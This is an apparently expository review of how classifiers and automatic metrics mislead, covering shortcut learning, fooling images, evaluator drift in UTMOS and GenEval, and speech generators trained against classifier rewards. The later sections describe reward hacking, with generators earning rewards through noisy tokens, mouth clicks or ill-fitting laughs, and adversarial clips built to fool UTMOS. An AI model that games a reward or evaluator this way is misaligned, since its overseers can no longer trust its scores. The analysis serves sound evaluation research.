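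The experiment used photographs, so it doesn't show how much speech classifiers depend on such patterns. If they do depend on them, testing on more human recordings may not reveal it. A generator won't necessarily reproduce the patterns, and an optimiser might add them through changes that nobody hears. A second classifier could have the same weakness. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also most easily fooled by changes computed for the original classifier.

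### Equal test scores, different cues

In a variant of the worked example, the voice gives the correct label for 95% of all clips, while the hum still does so for 95% of human recordings but not of generated clips. A model that follows the voice and a model that follows the hum get the same score on human recordings, but on generated clips the first scores 95% and the second 50%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. The training procedure could produce many models that do equally well on the test data, and it returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

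To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones. The team found similar variation in a larger model with much more pretraining, and in ten classifiers for a diabetic eye disease when tested on images from a new type of camera.

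Underspecification explains the differences between copies better than it explains the overall drop. Every copy of ResNet-50 did far worse on pixelated photographs. The average loss was 56 points, and the spread between copies was only 2.4 points. D'Amour and colleagues similarly treat a failure shared by all copies as a sign of a mismatch between the training data and the intended use, and variation between copies as a sign of underspecification.

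Developers can check for this fairly easily by comparing several copies of an SER model. If the copies score equally well on human speech but rank TTS systems differently, the ranking from any single copy is unreliable. Agreement is less informative, because every copy may have learned to rely on the same hum.

### Images made to raise a classifier's score

In natural data, cues usually occur together. A photograph that shows red stitching on white leather nearly always contains a baseball. A generator can produce the stitching without the ball, and a search for high-scoring images will find such images if the stitching alone is enough for a high score.

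*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) demonstrated this with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class, made random changes to copies of the stored images, and kept any copy that scored higher. It repeated this selection on a proxy score over thousands of generations.

An evolutionary algorithm soon produced images that a classifier labelled as handwritten digits with more than 99.99% confidence, although people could not recognise them as digits. ImageNet classifiers were harder to fool when the algorithm changed individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only about 22%, but images for 45 classes reached 99%. When the algorithm drew regular shapes and repeated patterns instead, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. People would not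 have guessed the labels of most of these images but could often see the connection once they knew the label. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a discriminative classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, including regions far from any photograph, and its training doesn't require low confidence there. Some of the images also fooled other networks. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, which has a different design, so a second classifier would have caught most of them but not all.

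The team retrained the classifiers with the fooling images as an extra class. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. For ImageNet, the median confidence that a new search could reach fell from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the drawing method. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same method into the class for fooling images.

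Changing how the classifier learns can make the results of such a search more recognisable. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used adversarial training, which minimises the average of

max L(x + δ, y), over permitted changes δ,

where L is the classifier's loss. In practice, the procedure finds a small change that makes each training image harder to classify, and trains the classifier on the altered image. Non-robust features become less useful, because such a change can reverse them. The team then took random starting images with the average statistics of a class and followed the classifier's gradient to raise the score for that class. This produced recognisable animals and objects, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet.

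Two metrics gave conflicting results for the quality of these images. Their Inception Score, which depends on another classifier's confidence, was 259, higher than the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was much worse than BigGAN's, at 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that images optimised against one classifier also tend to make other classifiers confident, which would inflate the Inception Score.

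Adversarial training does not remove every shortcut. One adversarially trained classifier distinguished horses from zebras by the background instead of the animals. The background is a large, visible cue, so small changes to the image cannot easily reverse it.

The generated images depend on the search method as well as the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues found that penalising extreme pixel values made their images more recognisable but slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produces varied images by optimising against a discriminative model, without training a generator.

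### Have larger or more robust models changed the picture?

Classifiers have improved a great deal since these experiments, but recent studies still find confident labels on meaningless images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed a classifier's gradient until its confidence in a class passed 90%. They repeated this many times and measured how widely the resulting images varied. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, their main measure is

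(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

which equals 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and rises to the total number of directions when it is spread evenly.

The result for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The same test on CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well an image matches a text, used a similarity threshold instead of 90% confidence. The images looked like noise, and the result was above 135,000 out of 150,528, much the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

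Robust training helped, lowering the measure to about 250 for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Searches for a few classes, including horse and deer, produced recognisable images. The figures partly reflect the method, since each search began with noise and stopped as soon as it reached the threshold. They show that a search can reach a confident label from almost any noise image, but they don't measure how often a trained generator would produce images like the ones the searches found.

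Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, visible changes to images without changing the classifier's correct label. The images turned into coloured noise, but the classifier stayed almost 100% confident. A separately trained classifier recognised only about 49% of the altered CIFAR-10 images, and checks based on the first classifier's confidence flagged none of them. Adversarial training did not reduce the problem, though the robust model Borji tested was much weaker than the best ones in Salvatore and colleagues' study. The human test had only five participants.

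Adversarially robust classifiers can be better guides for a generator than standard ones. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier for this purpose, citing a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. High test accuracy therefore does not show that following the gradient will improve the target property. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) finds that robust versions of CLIP also judge the visual similarity of images better, even when the images have not been altered to fool them.

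Larger models seem less prone to shortcuts but still use them. *From What to How* (2025) reports that larger versions of CLIP were better at separating true examples of a class from images that merely shared a misleading cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the strongest often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen but somewhat reduced their overall performance. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

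### How to tell whether an error comes from a shortcut

A drop in accuracy on generated clips is only a possible sign that a classifier uses a shortcut (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). The emotional cues may instead be intact but produce embeddings that fall on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. The clip may also not express the intended emotion, or people may disagree about what it expresses. Each explanation predicts different observations.

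| Explanation | What a developer would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Changing one suspected cue changes the label, although listeners still hear the same emotion |
| Shifted embedding | Listeners hear the intended emotion, no single cue controls the label, and one correction to all synthetic embeddings restores accuracy |
| Missing information | Listeners who don't know the intended emotion cannot identify it |
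| Ambiguous labels | Listeners disagree with each other, and the classifier's errors are concentrated on the clips that divide them |

The most direct evidence for a shortcut comes from changing only the suspected cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings in which one sound regularly accompanied another, such as wind with birds, then tested each classifier with and without the accompanying sound. Removing that sound significantly reduced performance for four of the five pairs, but not for the fifth, dogs and clocks. A misleading correlation in the training data can therefore lead a classifier to learn a shortcut, but does not always do so.

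A developer can also remove the target property from the input and check whether the classifier is still accurate. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) does this with classifiers that detect illness from speech, testing them on only the parts of recordings without speech. A classifier that still succeeds is probably using the recording conditions. The equivalent test for an SER model would score only the pauses.

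Retraining the final layer on labelled synthetic clips is harder to interpret. If it works, the embedding still contains information about the emotion, but that could be the case whether the classifier learned a shortcut or the embedding shifted. If it fails, the classifier may still have learned a shortcut, because doing so can damage the core feature. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that in vision models this damage occurs mostly in the later layers.

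An embedding can also lose information about emotion because its training never required it. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) added recordings of isolated words, paired with their transcripts, to the training of an audio model. Keyword-spotting accuracy rose by 76 points, while emotion accuracy on RAVDESS fell from 34.8% to 21.1%. Brief training on CREMA-D, where actors speak the same sentences in different emotions, then raised emotion accuracy to 53.7% and lowered keyword accuracy by about six points. The model evidently had enough capacity for both tasks, so a lack of capacity does not explain the loss.

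More than one explanation can apply to the same clip. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) notes that adding noise to an image makes it both less like the training images and harder to assign to a class. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a method for splitting a drop in accuracy into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in how inputs relate to labels. Like reweighting, the method works only for kinds of input that occur in both datasets.

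By these standards, the evidence that emotion2vec relies on a shortcut is incomplete. Ge and colleagues' annotators knew the intended emotion, so their judgements can't rule out missing information or ambiguous labels as causes of the errors. The copy trained on synthetic speech succeeded, which shows that the audio contains patterns that match the intended emotion, but not that people hear them. A shortcut remains only one plausible explanation because the experiments never varied one acoustic cue while holding the emotional performance fixed.

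## Can a score mislead when nothing was trained to raise it?

A developer who uses a classifier only to report results avoids the risk that the generator will learn to exploit it, but the scores can still be wrong. UTMOS predicts how natural a speech clip will sound to listeners, and GenEval automatically tests image generators. Their scores matched human judgements well at first. Later studies found that UTMOS could not rank newer voices on some kinds of speech, and that GenEval scored one recent image generator 17.7 percentage points too low.

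### The evidence behind UTMOS

Saeki, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *UTMOS*, describe a predictor they built for the first VoiceMOS Challenge, held in 2022. They took models that had learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings and trained them further on 4,974 clips with listeners' ratings. Part of this training compares two clips at a time. If the listeners' scores for the clips differ by d and the predictor's scores differ by d̂, the loss is

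max(0, |d − d̂| − α),

which is zero unless the predictor gets the difference wrong by more than a margin α. This encourages it to put clips in the right order.

The complete entry combined 17 of these networks with 48 simpler models and reached a system-level rank correlation of 0.936, where 1 is a perfect match. To calculate this, the organisers average the scores of each speech system's clips, rank the systems by their averages and compare that ranking with the listeners' ranking.

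This was an easier task than judging a new voice. The clips came mostly from past speech synthesis contests, and 175 of the 187 systems in the test set also had clips in the training set. The organisers call the task "in-domain" in *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025).

The correlation also depends on how much the systems differ in quality. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reused the same recordings but took ratings from new listening tests that covered only the better systems. The correlation for SSL-MOS, an earlier predictor trained on the original ratings, fell from about 0.92 on the full range to 0.745 among the best 25% of systems and 0.609 among the best 12%, although the generators had not changed. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because systems of similar quality are harder to rank. However,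 one team reached 0.943 and 0.952 on the same two tests, so the listeners' ranking was predictable, at least from public recordings whose original ratings the entrants could consult.

In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) tested automatic scores on 20 TTS systems released between 2022 and 2024. They asked 200 people to rate the systems on four kinds of speech and calculated how well each score ranked them. The table includes UTMOSv2, a successor to UTMOS that also analyses the clip's spectrogram, and NISQA, a separate quality predictor.

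| Score | Clean audiobooks | Noisy audiobooks | YouTube speech | Children's speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| NISQA | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.32 | −0.29 |
| TTSDS2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

With only 20 systems, UTMOS's values for YouTube and children's speech are indistinguishable from no relationship. TTSDS2, Minixhofer and colleagues' own score, compares a whole collection of synthetic clips with a collection of human recordings instead of rating each clip.

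### Actors who scored below every synthetic voice

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) compares human speakers and six commercial TTS systems. Actors improvised 120 turns as customer-service representatives, and the systems spoke the same words, using eight voices each. Listeners heard the customer's preceding turn and then two versions of the reply. Half of the listeners chose the version that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the agent they would rather talk to.

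In the first study, 455 listeners compared the systems. The team then used a statistical model to relate their choices to scores from UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and a version of NISQA made for synthetic speech. Listeners were less likely to pick a clip as the more human one if it had the higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 score. NISQA scores had no association with this choice, and none of the three reliably predicted which agent people would rather talk to. The results were the same when the team controlled for each system's overall strength, so a single unpopular system with high scores does not explain them.

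In the second study, 199 listeners compared the systems with the actors. On average, they chose the system as more human in 19% of trials, yet all three predictors scored the actors below all six systems. A developer who relied on these scores would conclude that every system had surpassed human speech.

The setting was narrow, and every clip passed through a simulated telephone line, which removes sound below 300 Hz and above 3,400 Hz. The team found the same pattern when it scored the clips before adding the telephone effect, so the effect does not explain the predictors' errors. But listeners heard only the telephone versions, so the study doesn't show how they would have judged the full-quality audio. The turns were also short and in English, and the systems had no information about the conversation or instructions about delivery, which probably helped the actors. The link between scores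 and choices is a correlation, so it does not identify which properties of a clip raised its UTMOS score.

### Which flaws do the predictors miss?

Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*. They changed one property of Japanese speech at a time and compared ratings from 15 native listeners with those from six predictors. When they added noise, clipping or heavy compression, UTMOS ranked the conditions almost as the listeners did, with a correlation of 0.929.

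Accent errors gave a very different result. In Japanese, the pattern of high and low pitch can change a word's meaning, so native listeners notice mistakes easily. Takagi and colleagues had a TTS system speak the same sentences with some or most of these patterns reversed. The average human rating fell from 4.00 with no reversals to 2.16 with the most reversals. The UTMOS score rose from 3.44 to 3.47, and no predictor's score changed by more than 0.1.

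Most of the predictors also favoured deeper voices. Across 20 human speakers, the correlation between average pitch and score was −0.53 for UTMOS and −0.72 for UTMOSv2, but only −0.06 for listeners' ratings. This bias could change the result of a comparison between two TTS products whose default voices differ in pitch. Saeki and colleagues trained UTMOS on pitch-shifted copies of clips that kept their original ratings. This should have discouraged the bias, but they limited the shifts to three semitones.

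None of the predictors had trained on Japanese speech, so part of the insensitivity to accent may come from the unfamiliar language. The finding still fits Girard and colleagues' results, in which listeners tended to favour faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses. If modern systems differ mainly in such aspects of delivery, a predictor that responds to noise and distortion has little basis for telling them apart. It might also give an actor a low score for a slightly noisy recording, though Girard and colleagues did not test this.

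### Lowering the quality while the score stays the same

Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, searched deliberately for clips that UTMOS would misjudge. They started with 30 recordings of read English that UTMOS scored between 4 and 5. For each original recording x₀, they looked for a clip x that was as different as possible but had nearly the same score, by minimising

−‖x − x₀‖ + λ · |g(x) − g(x₀)|,

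where g is the UTMOS score and λ sets how strongly the search holds it steady. Distance from the original served as a substitute for lost quality, since nobody could run a listening test after every step.

They ran the search on the waveform, on a mel-spectrogram that a vocoder then turned into sound, and on the internal codes of EnCodec, a neural audio compressor. All three searches produced badly degraded clips with high scores. On the waveform, the first step drowned out the speech with white noise and the score dropped sharply. Later steps made small changes to the noise until the score recovered. Random noise lowered UTMOS as expected, so the predictor is sensitive to noise in general but not to every kind that a search can construct.

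The evidence that these clips sounded bad comes from PESQ, a standard measure that compares a clip with its clean original, and from Huang and Toda's own inspection. They did not include the clips in their listening test.

The reverse attack, lowering the score while preserving the quality, was much harder. A small change to an image's pixels can leave the pictured object intact, but noise or distortion in a voice is itself a loss of quality, so a change that lowers the score is likely to be audible. Fourteen listeners rated the originals 4.46 on average and the highest-rated set of attacked clips 3.61.

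Even these partial successes could mislead someone comparing two systems. Listeners rated one set of clips altered through EnCodec at 3.11 and clips with plain random noise at 2.01. UTMOS scored them at 1.36 and 2.51, so it put the two sets in the wrong order by more than a point.

Since the clips came from a search, they don't show how often an ordinary TTS system would produce similar ones. Huang and Toda accept UTMOS as a passive measure if people interpret it cautiously, but consider it particularly unreliable as a training reward.

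### GenEval and newer image generators

GenEval has been used on successive generators for longer. For *GENEVAL*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) wrote 553 short prompts that specify objects and sometimes their number, colour or position. An object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, locates the objects in each generated image. Simple rules then check their number and relative position. To check colour, the test crops the image to each object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to choose the best-matching colour name. An image passes only if it meets every requirement. On 1,200 images, these verdicts agreed with people's 83% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 88% of the time.

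In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight generators. The first two columns of figures below show the share of images that GenEval accepted and the share that people accepted. The last column shows the calculated score each generator would receive from a judge that fails 20% of good images and passes 20% of bad ones.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Judge with fixed 20% error rates |
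|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 65.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 66.2% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 63.9% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 75.9% |

The gap between GenEval's scores and human judgements reaches 17.7 points for Gemini, while papers in this field often report gains of two or three points. GenEval also ranks Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people accepted more images from Gemini than from any other generator.

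Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, and attribute it to newer generators producing images that differ from the judge's training data. In COCO photographs, for example, a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. When Bagel drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench.

The calculation in the last column suggests that the gap widens partly because newer generators produce fewer bad images. When about half of a generator's images are bad, the number wrongly passed roughly cancels out the number wrongly failed. But when nearly all the images are good, few bad ones can be wrongly passed, so the score falls well below the actual share of good images. Assuming fixed error rates of 20% gives a score within about a point of GenEval's actual score for four of the generators, including the two oldest and Gemini. The small gaps for the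 oldest generators therefore do not show that GenEval was accurate on individual images, and the large gap for Gemini does not by itself show that the detector handles newer images worse.

People rated Qwen-Image and Gemini almost equally, but their GenEval scores differ by six points. Fixed error rates cannot explain this difference, so the detector must make different errors on the two generators' images. A developer could correct for such errors only with human labels for images from the generator being scored.

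Kamath and colleagues found stronger evidence of drift in a newer kind of judge. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. They tested it with three models released between August 2024 and September 2025, measuring how reliably good images scored higher than bad ones. This measure does not depend on the share of good images. Each model did well on images from generators older than itself and worse on images from later ones. Newer images may also contain subtler mistakes, which could explain some of the decline.

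An alternative metric, Soft-TIFA, uses a separate question for each object, attribute and relation, and averages the probabilities of the correct answers. It declined less on newer generators. But on GenEval 2, whose harder prompts have up to ten requirements each, the stricter version of Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 44.6%, while people judged only 31.0% of the images fully correct.

### What did GPT-5.5 find among the failed images?

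Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, used GPT-5.5 to check 227 images that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (84%). This shows that two automatic judges disagree, but it doesn't show how many of the images people would accept.

The images came from the team's own system, EPIC, which repeatedly edits or regenerates an image until it appears to meet the prompt. EPIC scored 90.0% on GenEval, behind two rival methods at 96.4% and 96.3%. The audit covered only failed images from EPIC, so it can't show how the three methods would rank after correction.

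The method that scored 96.4% generated 32 images per prompt and used a vision-language model to select one. A single image from the same generator passed 85.0% of the time. The share of good images that GenEval fails is evidently not one fifth for every source. The selection may have favoured plain views that a detector recognises easily.

Researchers still use GenEval, with varying caution. *LEDGE* (2026) uses GenEval's stated reasons for 3,802 failures as reference diagnoses for repairing images. If the detector has overlooked an object, an instruction to add it could spoil a correct image. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports GenEval together with GenEval 2 and an inspection of sample images, and warns that a score below 95% does not necessarily mean the images fail to match their prompts.

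### Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance

Two older image metrics rely on Inception, a classifier trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For each generated image x, Inception gives a probability p(y | x) to every class y. The Inception Score is

IS = exp( Eₓ [ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ),

where Eₓ is the average over generated images and p(y) is the average of the classifier's predictions for them. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. If it is certain about every image and all 1,000 classes are equally common, the score is 1,000. If only ten classes appear, equally often, the score is 10.

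ImageNet's classes therefore determine what counts as quality and variety. A generator of excellent human faces may score badly because ImageNet has no class for faces. A generator that produces only one picture per class can get the maximum score. Images that Santurkar and colleagues made with a robust classifier showed that high confidence does not guarantee realism.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses numbers from inside the Inception network, before the final classification, and summarises the real and the generated images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features. With a tilde marking the generated set, the distance is

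FID = ‖μ − μ̃‖² + Tr( Σ + Σ̃ − 2(Σ̃^½ Σ Σ̃^½)^½ ),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A distance of zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. The features come from learning to separate ImageNet's classes, so a visible flaw that is irrelevant to those classes may have little effect. FID also takes no account of the prompt, as Ghosh and colleagues point out. A realistic dog counts just as much when the user asked for a cat.

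Minixhofer and colleagues' results for speech suggest that the choice of features matters as well as the formula. TTSDS2 uses the same kind of distance on features related to pitch, speaking rate, speaker identity and intelligibility. In their test, Fréchet Audio Distance used general audio features, and its correlation with listeners' ratings changed sign depending on the kind of speech. TTSDS2 also averages over many features and includes a comparison with noise, so the choice of features may not explain the whole difference.

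Kamath and colleagues report that the field has moved towards using vision-language models to check whether an image matches its prompt. Mun and colleagues, for example, used Soft-TIFA, VQAScore, a separate model of visual quality, and human comparisons. Measured by Soft-TIFA, accuracy on GenEval 2 rose from 34% for a single image to 71% with EPIC. In the human comparisons, which used a different set of prompts, people showed no significant preference between EPIC and any of the other methods.

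### Do researchers cause drift by selecting models on the benchmark?

Teams may also cause drift by keeping the versions that score well. Kamath and colleagues list eleven papers on image generators that use GenEval as a primary evaluation. Selecting versions this way should favour images that suit GenEval's detector and inflate the scores. But GenEval's scores for recent generators are too low, so selection cannot be the main cause of the overall gap.

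It might help explain why the gap differs between generators. Kamath and colleagues also tested six of the generators with longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. GenEval underrated Flux.1-dev by 15.7 points and Gemini by 14.6, and neither generator's paper is on the list. The gap was between 6.7 and 10.3 points for the four generators whose papers are on the list. One would expect this difference if teams that watched their GenEval scores had moved towards images that the detector recognises. But six generators are too few to confirm this, the list is not exhaustive, and the generators also differ in age and training data.

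The 2024 VoiceMOS results show that a speech predictor's ranking can get much worse even without new generators or selection by score. Selection may have contributed to the result with human actors, since TTS developers can use UTMOS to choose between versions of a system, while the actors were not selected this way. Girard and colleagues do not establish whether the six companies used UTMOS for this purpose. A direct test would ask people to rate both the versions a team kept because of their scores and the versions it rejected.

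## What happens when a speech generator is trained to please a classifier?

When a developer uses a classifier's score as a reward, the score nearly always rises, but what listeners hear changes less predictably. In the experiments below, an emotion reward made a synthetic voice sound more emotional but also introduced clicks. Two teams rewarded clear pronunciation in almost the same way, yet listeners reacted very differently to the results.

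### How DiffRO passes a classifier's judgement to the generator

*Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) introduced differentiable reward optimisation (DiffRO), the gradient-based method that CosyVoice 3 also uses. The paper applied DiffRO to CosyVoice 2 and trained only that system's first stage, the language model that predicts speech tokens.

The language model gives each possible token a probability. Normally the system then picks one token, and this hard choice blocks the gradient, because a slight change in the probabilities usually leads to the same pick. DiffRO instead uses a method called Gumbel-Softmax, which gives token q the weight

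w_q = exp((log p_q + g_q) / τ) / Σᵣ exp((log pᵣ + gᵣ) / τ),

where p_q is the token's probability, g_q is random noise and τ is a temperature. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one token, much as in ordinary sampling, but every weight still changes smoothly with the probabilities.

A reward model reads the weighted tokens directly, so training does not need to produce any audio. It has separate outputs for the transcript, the emotion, the predicted MOS, the speaker's age and gender, and sound events. The reward adds up the log-probabilities of the desired answers:

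R = Σᵢ log P(Aᵢ = targetᵢ | tokens).

If the target is anger, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the log-probability term from −0.69 to −0.11. The gradient of R passes back through the reward model and the token weights into the language model.

Rewarding only the correct transcript improved CosyVoice 2's pronunciation, cutting its error rate from 1.56% to 0.78% on a Chinese test set and from 2.75% to 1.89% on an English one. Two separately built speech recognisers measured these errors, so the gain did not depend on quirks of the reward model.

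### The grader that also supplied the labels

For emotion, Gao and colleagues named an emotion in the prompt and rewarded tokens that the reward model classified as that emotion. They then classified the finished audio. The share of clips with the intended label rose from 77% to 90%, averaged over happy, sad and angry clips in Chinese and English. The largest gain was for sad Chinese clips, from 52% to 76%. Each combination of emotion and language had only 50 clips, so the smallest gains, of eight points, each amount to four clips.

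The classifier that graded these clips, emotion2vec-plus-large, had also supplied the emotion labels for the more than 13,000 hours of speech used to train the reward model. The reward model therefore learned to predict emotion2vec's labels, and the generator learned to produce speech that the reward model scored highly. If emotion2vec misclassifies a rasp as anger, the reward model will tend to learn the same error, the generator will produce rasps, and emotion2vec will count them as successes.

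The gain in this circular evaluation still shows that the effect remained after the tokens were converted into audio, because the reward model scored tokens and the grader scored audio. It does not show that people heard more emotion, since the study reports no listening test and emotion2vec makes many errors on CosyVoice 2's speech.

The trained system also began to add laughs, sobs and breaths. In one example, it laughs while reading a sentence about a quiet new neighbourhood library. Gao and colleagues present these sounds as a way to convey emotion, and people do laugh when they are happy. But a laugh may also be an easy way to get the "happy" label whether or not it suits the sentence, since a classifier that scores only the emotion doesn't measure that fit.

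Nie and colleagues write that their evaluation of HPRO avoids circularity because the reward model takes tokens as input while the metrics use the final audio. DiffRO had the same separation. In HPRO, too, emotion2vec-plus-large supplied the reward model's emotion labels, and Nie and colleagues describe both of their automatic emotion metrics as consistent with the reward's design.

Their listening test gives a reason to be careful with these metrics. Eighteen people gave IndexTTS 2 the highest rating for emotion, 3.69 against 3.65 for HPRO, while the automatic emotion-similarity score put IndexTTS 2 last of five systems. The difference between the ratings is tiny, and listeners judged whether the emotion suited the words, while the metric compared emotional similarity. Even so, a developer who relied on the metric alone would have rejected a system that listeners rated at least as highly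 as the others.

### Reaching a target in the tokens but not in the sound

Gao and colleagues also tried to control audio quality. They trained versions of the generator to reach a predicted MOS of 2, 3 or 4, including the low targets to test how much control the reward gave them. They scored each version's tokens with the reward model and its finished audio with a separate predictor, DNSMOS. They also converted the audio back into tokens and scored those with the reward model.

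| Version | Reward model, generated tokens | DNSMOS, final audio | Reward model, re-encoded audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| Target of 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| Target of 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| Target of 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

With a target of 2, the reward model scored the tokens 2.20, but the second predictor scored the audio 3.77, only slightly lower than before training. Disagreement between the two predictors explains only part of this gap, because the reward model still gave the audio 3.47 after it was re-encoded. Training lowered the reward model's score by 1.62 points for the original tokens but by only 0.41 for the re-encoded audio.

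Gao and colleagues explain that the language model learned to produce noisy tokens, but the later stages cleaned them up because they had been trained on clean audio. The generator earned the reward without changing the final audio as intended. This did no harm when the target was bad audio, but with a useful reward, the same gap between token and audio scores could hide a failure to improve the audio. With a target of 4, the score rose by 0.14 on the tokens but by only 0.02 on the audio.

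An emotion reward is probably less vulnerable to this problem. Ge and colleagues' experiment with true and predicted tokens suggests that the tokens in CosyVoice 2 largely determine how a sentence is delivered. Age and gender are harder to control through tokens because much of the information about the speaker enters during flow matching. Gao and colleagues had little success with either.

### Clicks that earned an emotion reward

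A team that included Gao and Du later examined DiffRO's emotional speech more closely in *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). They heard unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t", and concluded that these noises raised the emotion reward while making the speech worse. They did not report how often the noises occurred or test whether adding clicks to a clean recording raised its score, so the link between the clicks and the reward is a plausible interpretation.

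Their method, robust reward policy optimisation (RRPO), keeps DiffRO's training loop but changes the reward model. They fine-tuned the reward model on 10,000 Mandarin recordings of one male speaker, which people had labelled with five emotions, and made three changes to its training.

Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% anger with one of 92% anger and 2% for each of the other four emotions. This discourages the generator from exaggerating cues to make the classifier extremely confident, as it might otherwise do.

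Energy-adaptive mixing overlays a stretch of one clip's acoustic features on another clip. The stretch lasts at most half the clip, and the longer and louder it is, the more the label shifts towards the added emotion. A classifier trained on these mixtures should then change its prediction only a little when a sad clip contains a brief angry burst. This could also make it less sensitive to clicks, which are brief too.

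Adversarial training works much as it does for image classifiers, except that it alters a clip's internal embedding instead of the input itself. The change is

δ = 0.5 · ∇L / ‖∇L‖,

where ∇L is the gradient of the reward model's error. Because the change applies to the embedding and not to the sound, it does not guarantee resistance to any particular noise.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated ten test sentences for each emotion, scoring emotional expression and naturalness from 1 to 5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

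| Version of CosyVoice 2 | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on the emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

These ratings provide the human evidence that the original DiffRO study lacked. People heard more emotion in the speech generated after DiffRO training than in the original system's speech, so the reward did more than teach the generator to exploit the classifier's errors.

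The evidence that DiffRO damaged naturalness is weaker. Wang and colleagues call its naturalness substantially lower than that of plain fine-tuning, but the intervals for DiffRO (3.48 to 3.74) and plain fine-tuning (3.65 to 3.79) overlap. RRPO's naturalness interval also overlaps the one for plain fine-tuning, and its emotion interval overlaps DiffRO's. A difference can be real even when the intervals overlap, particularly when the same people rate every system, but Wang and colleagues report no test that compares the ratings listener by listener. RRPO had the best average on both scales. It was clearly better than the original system on both, and than plain fine-tuning in emotional expression.

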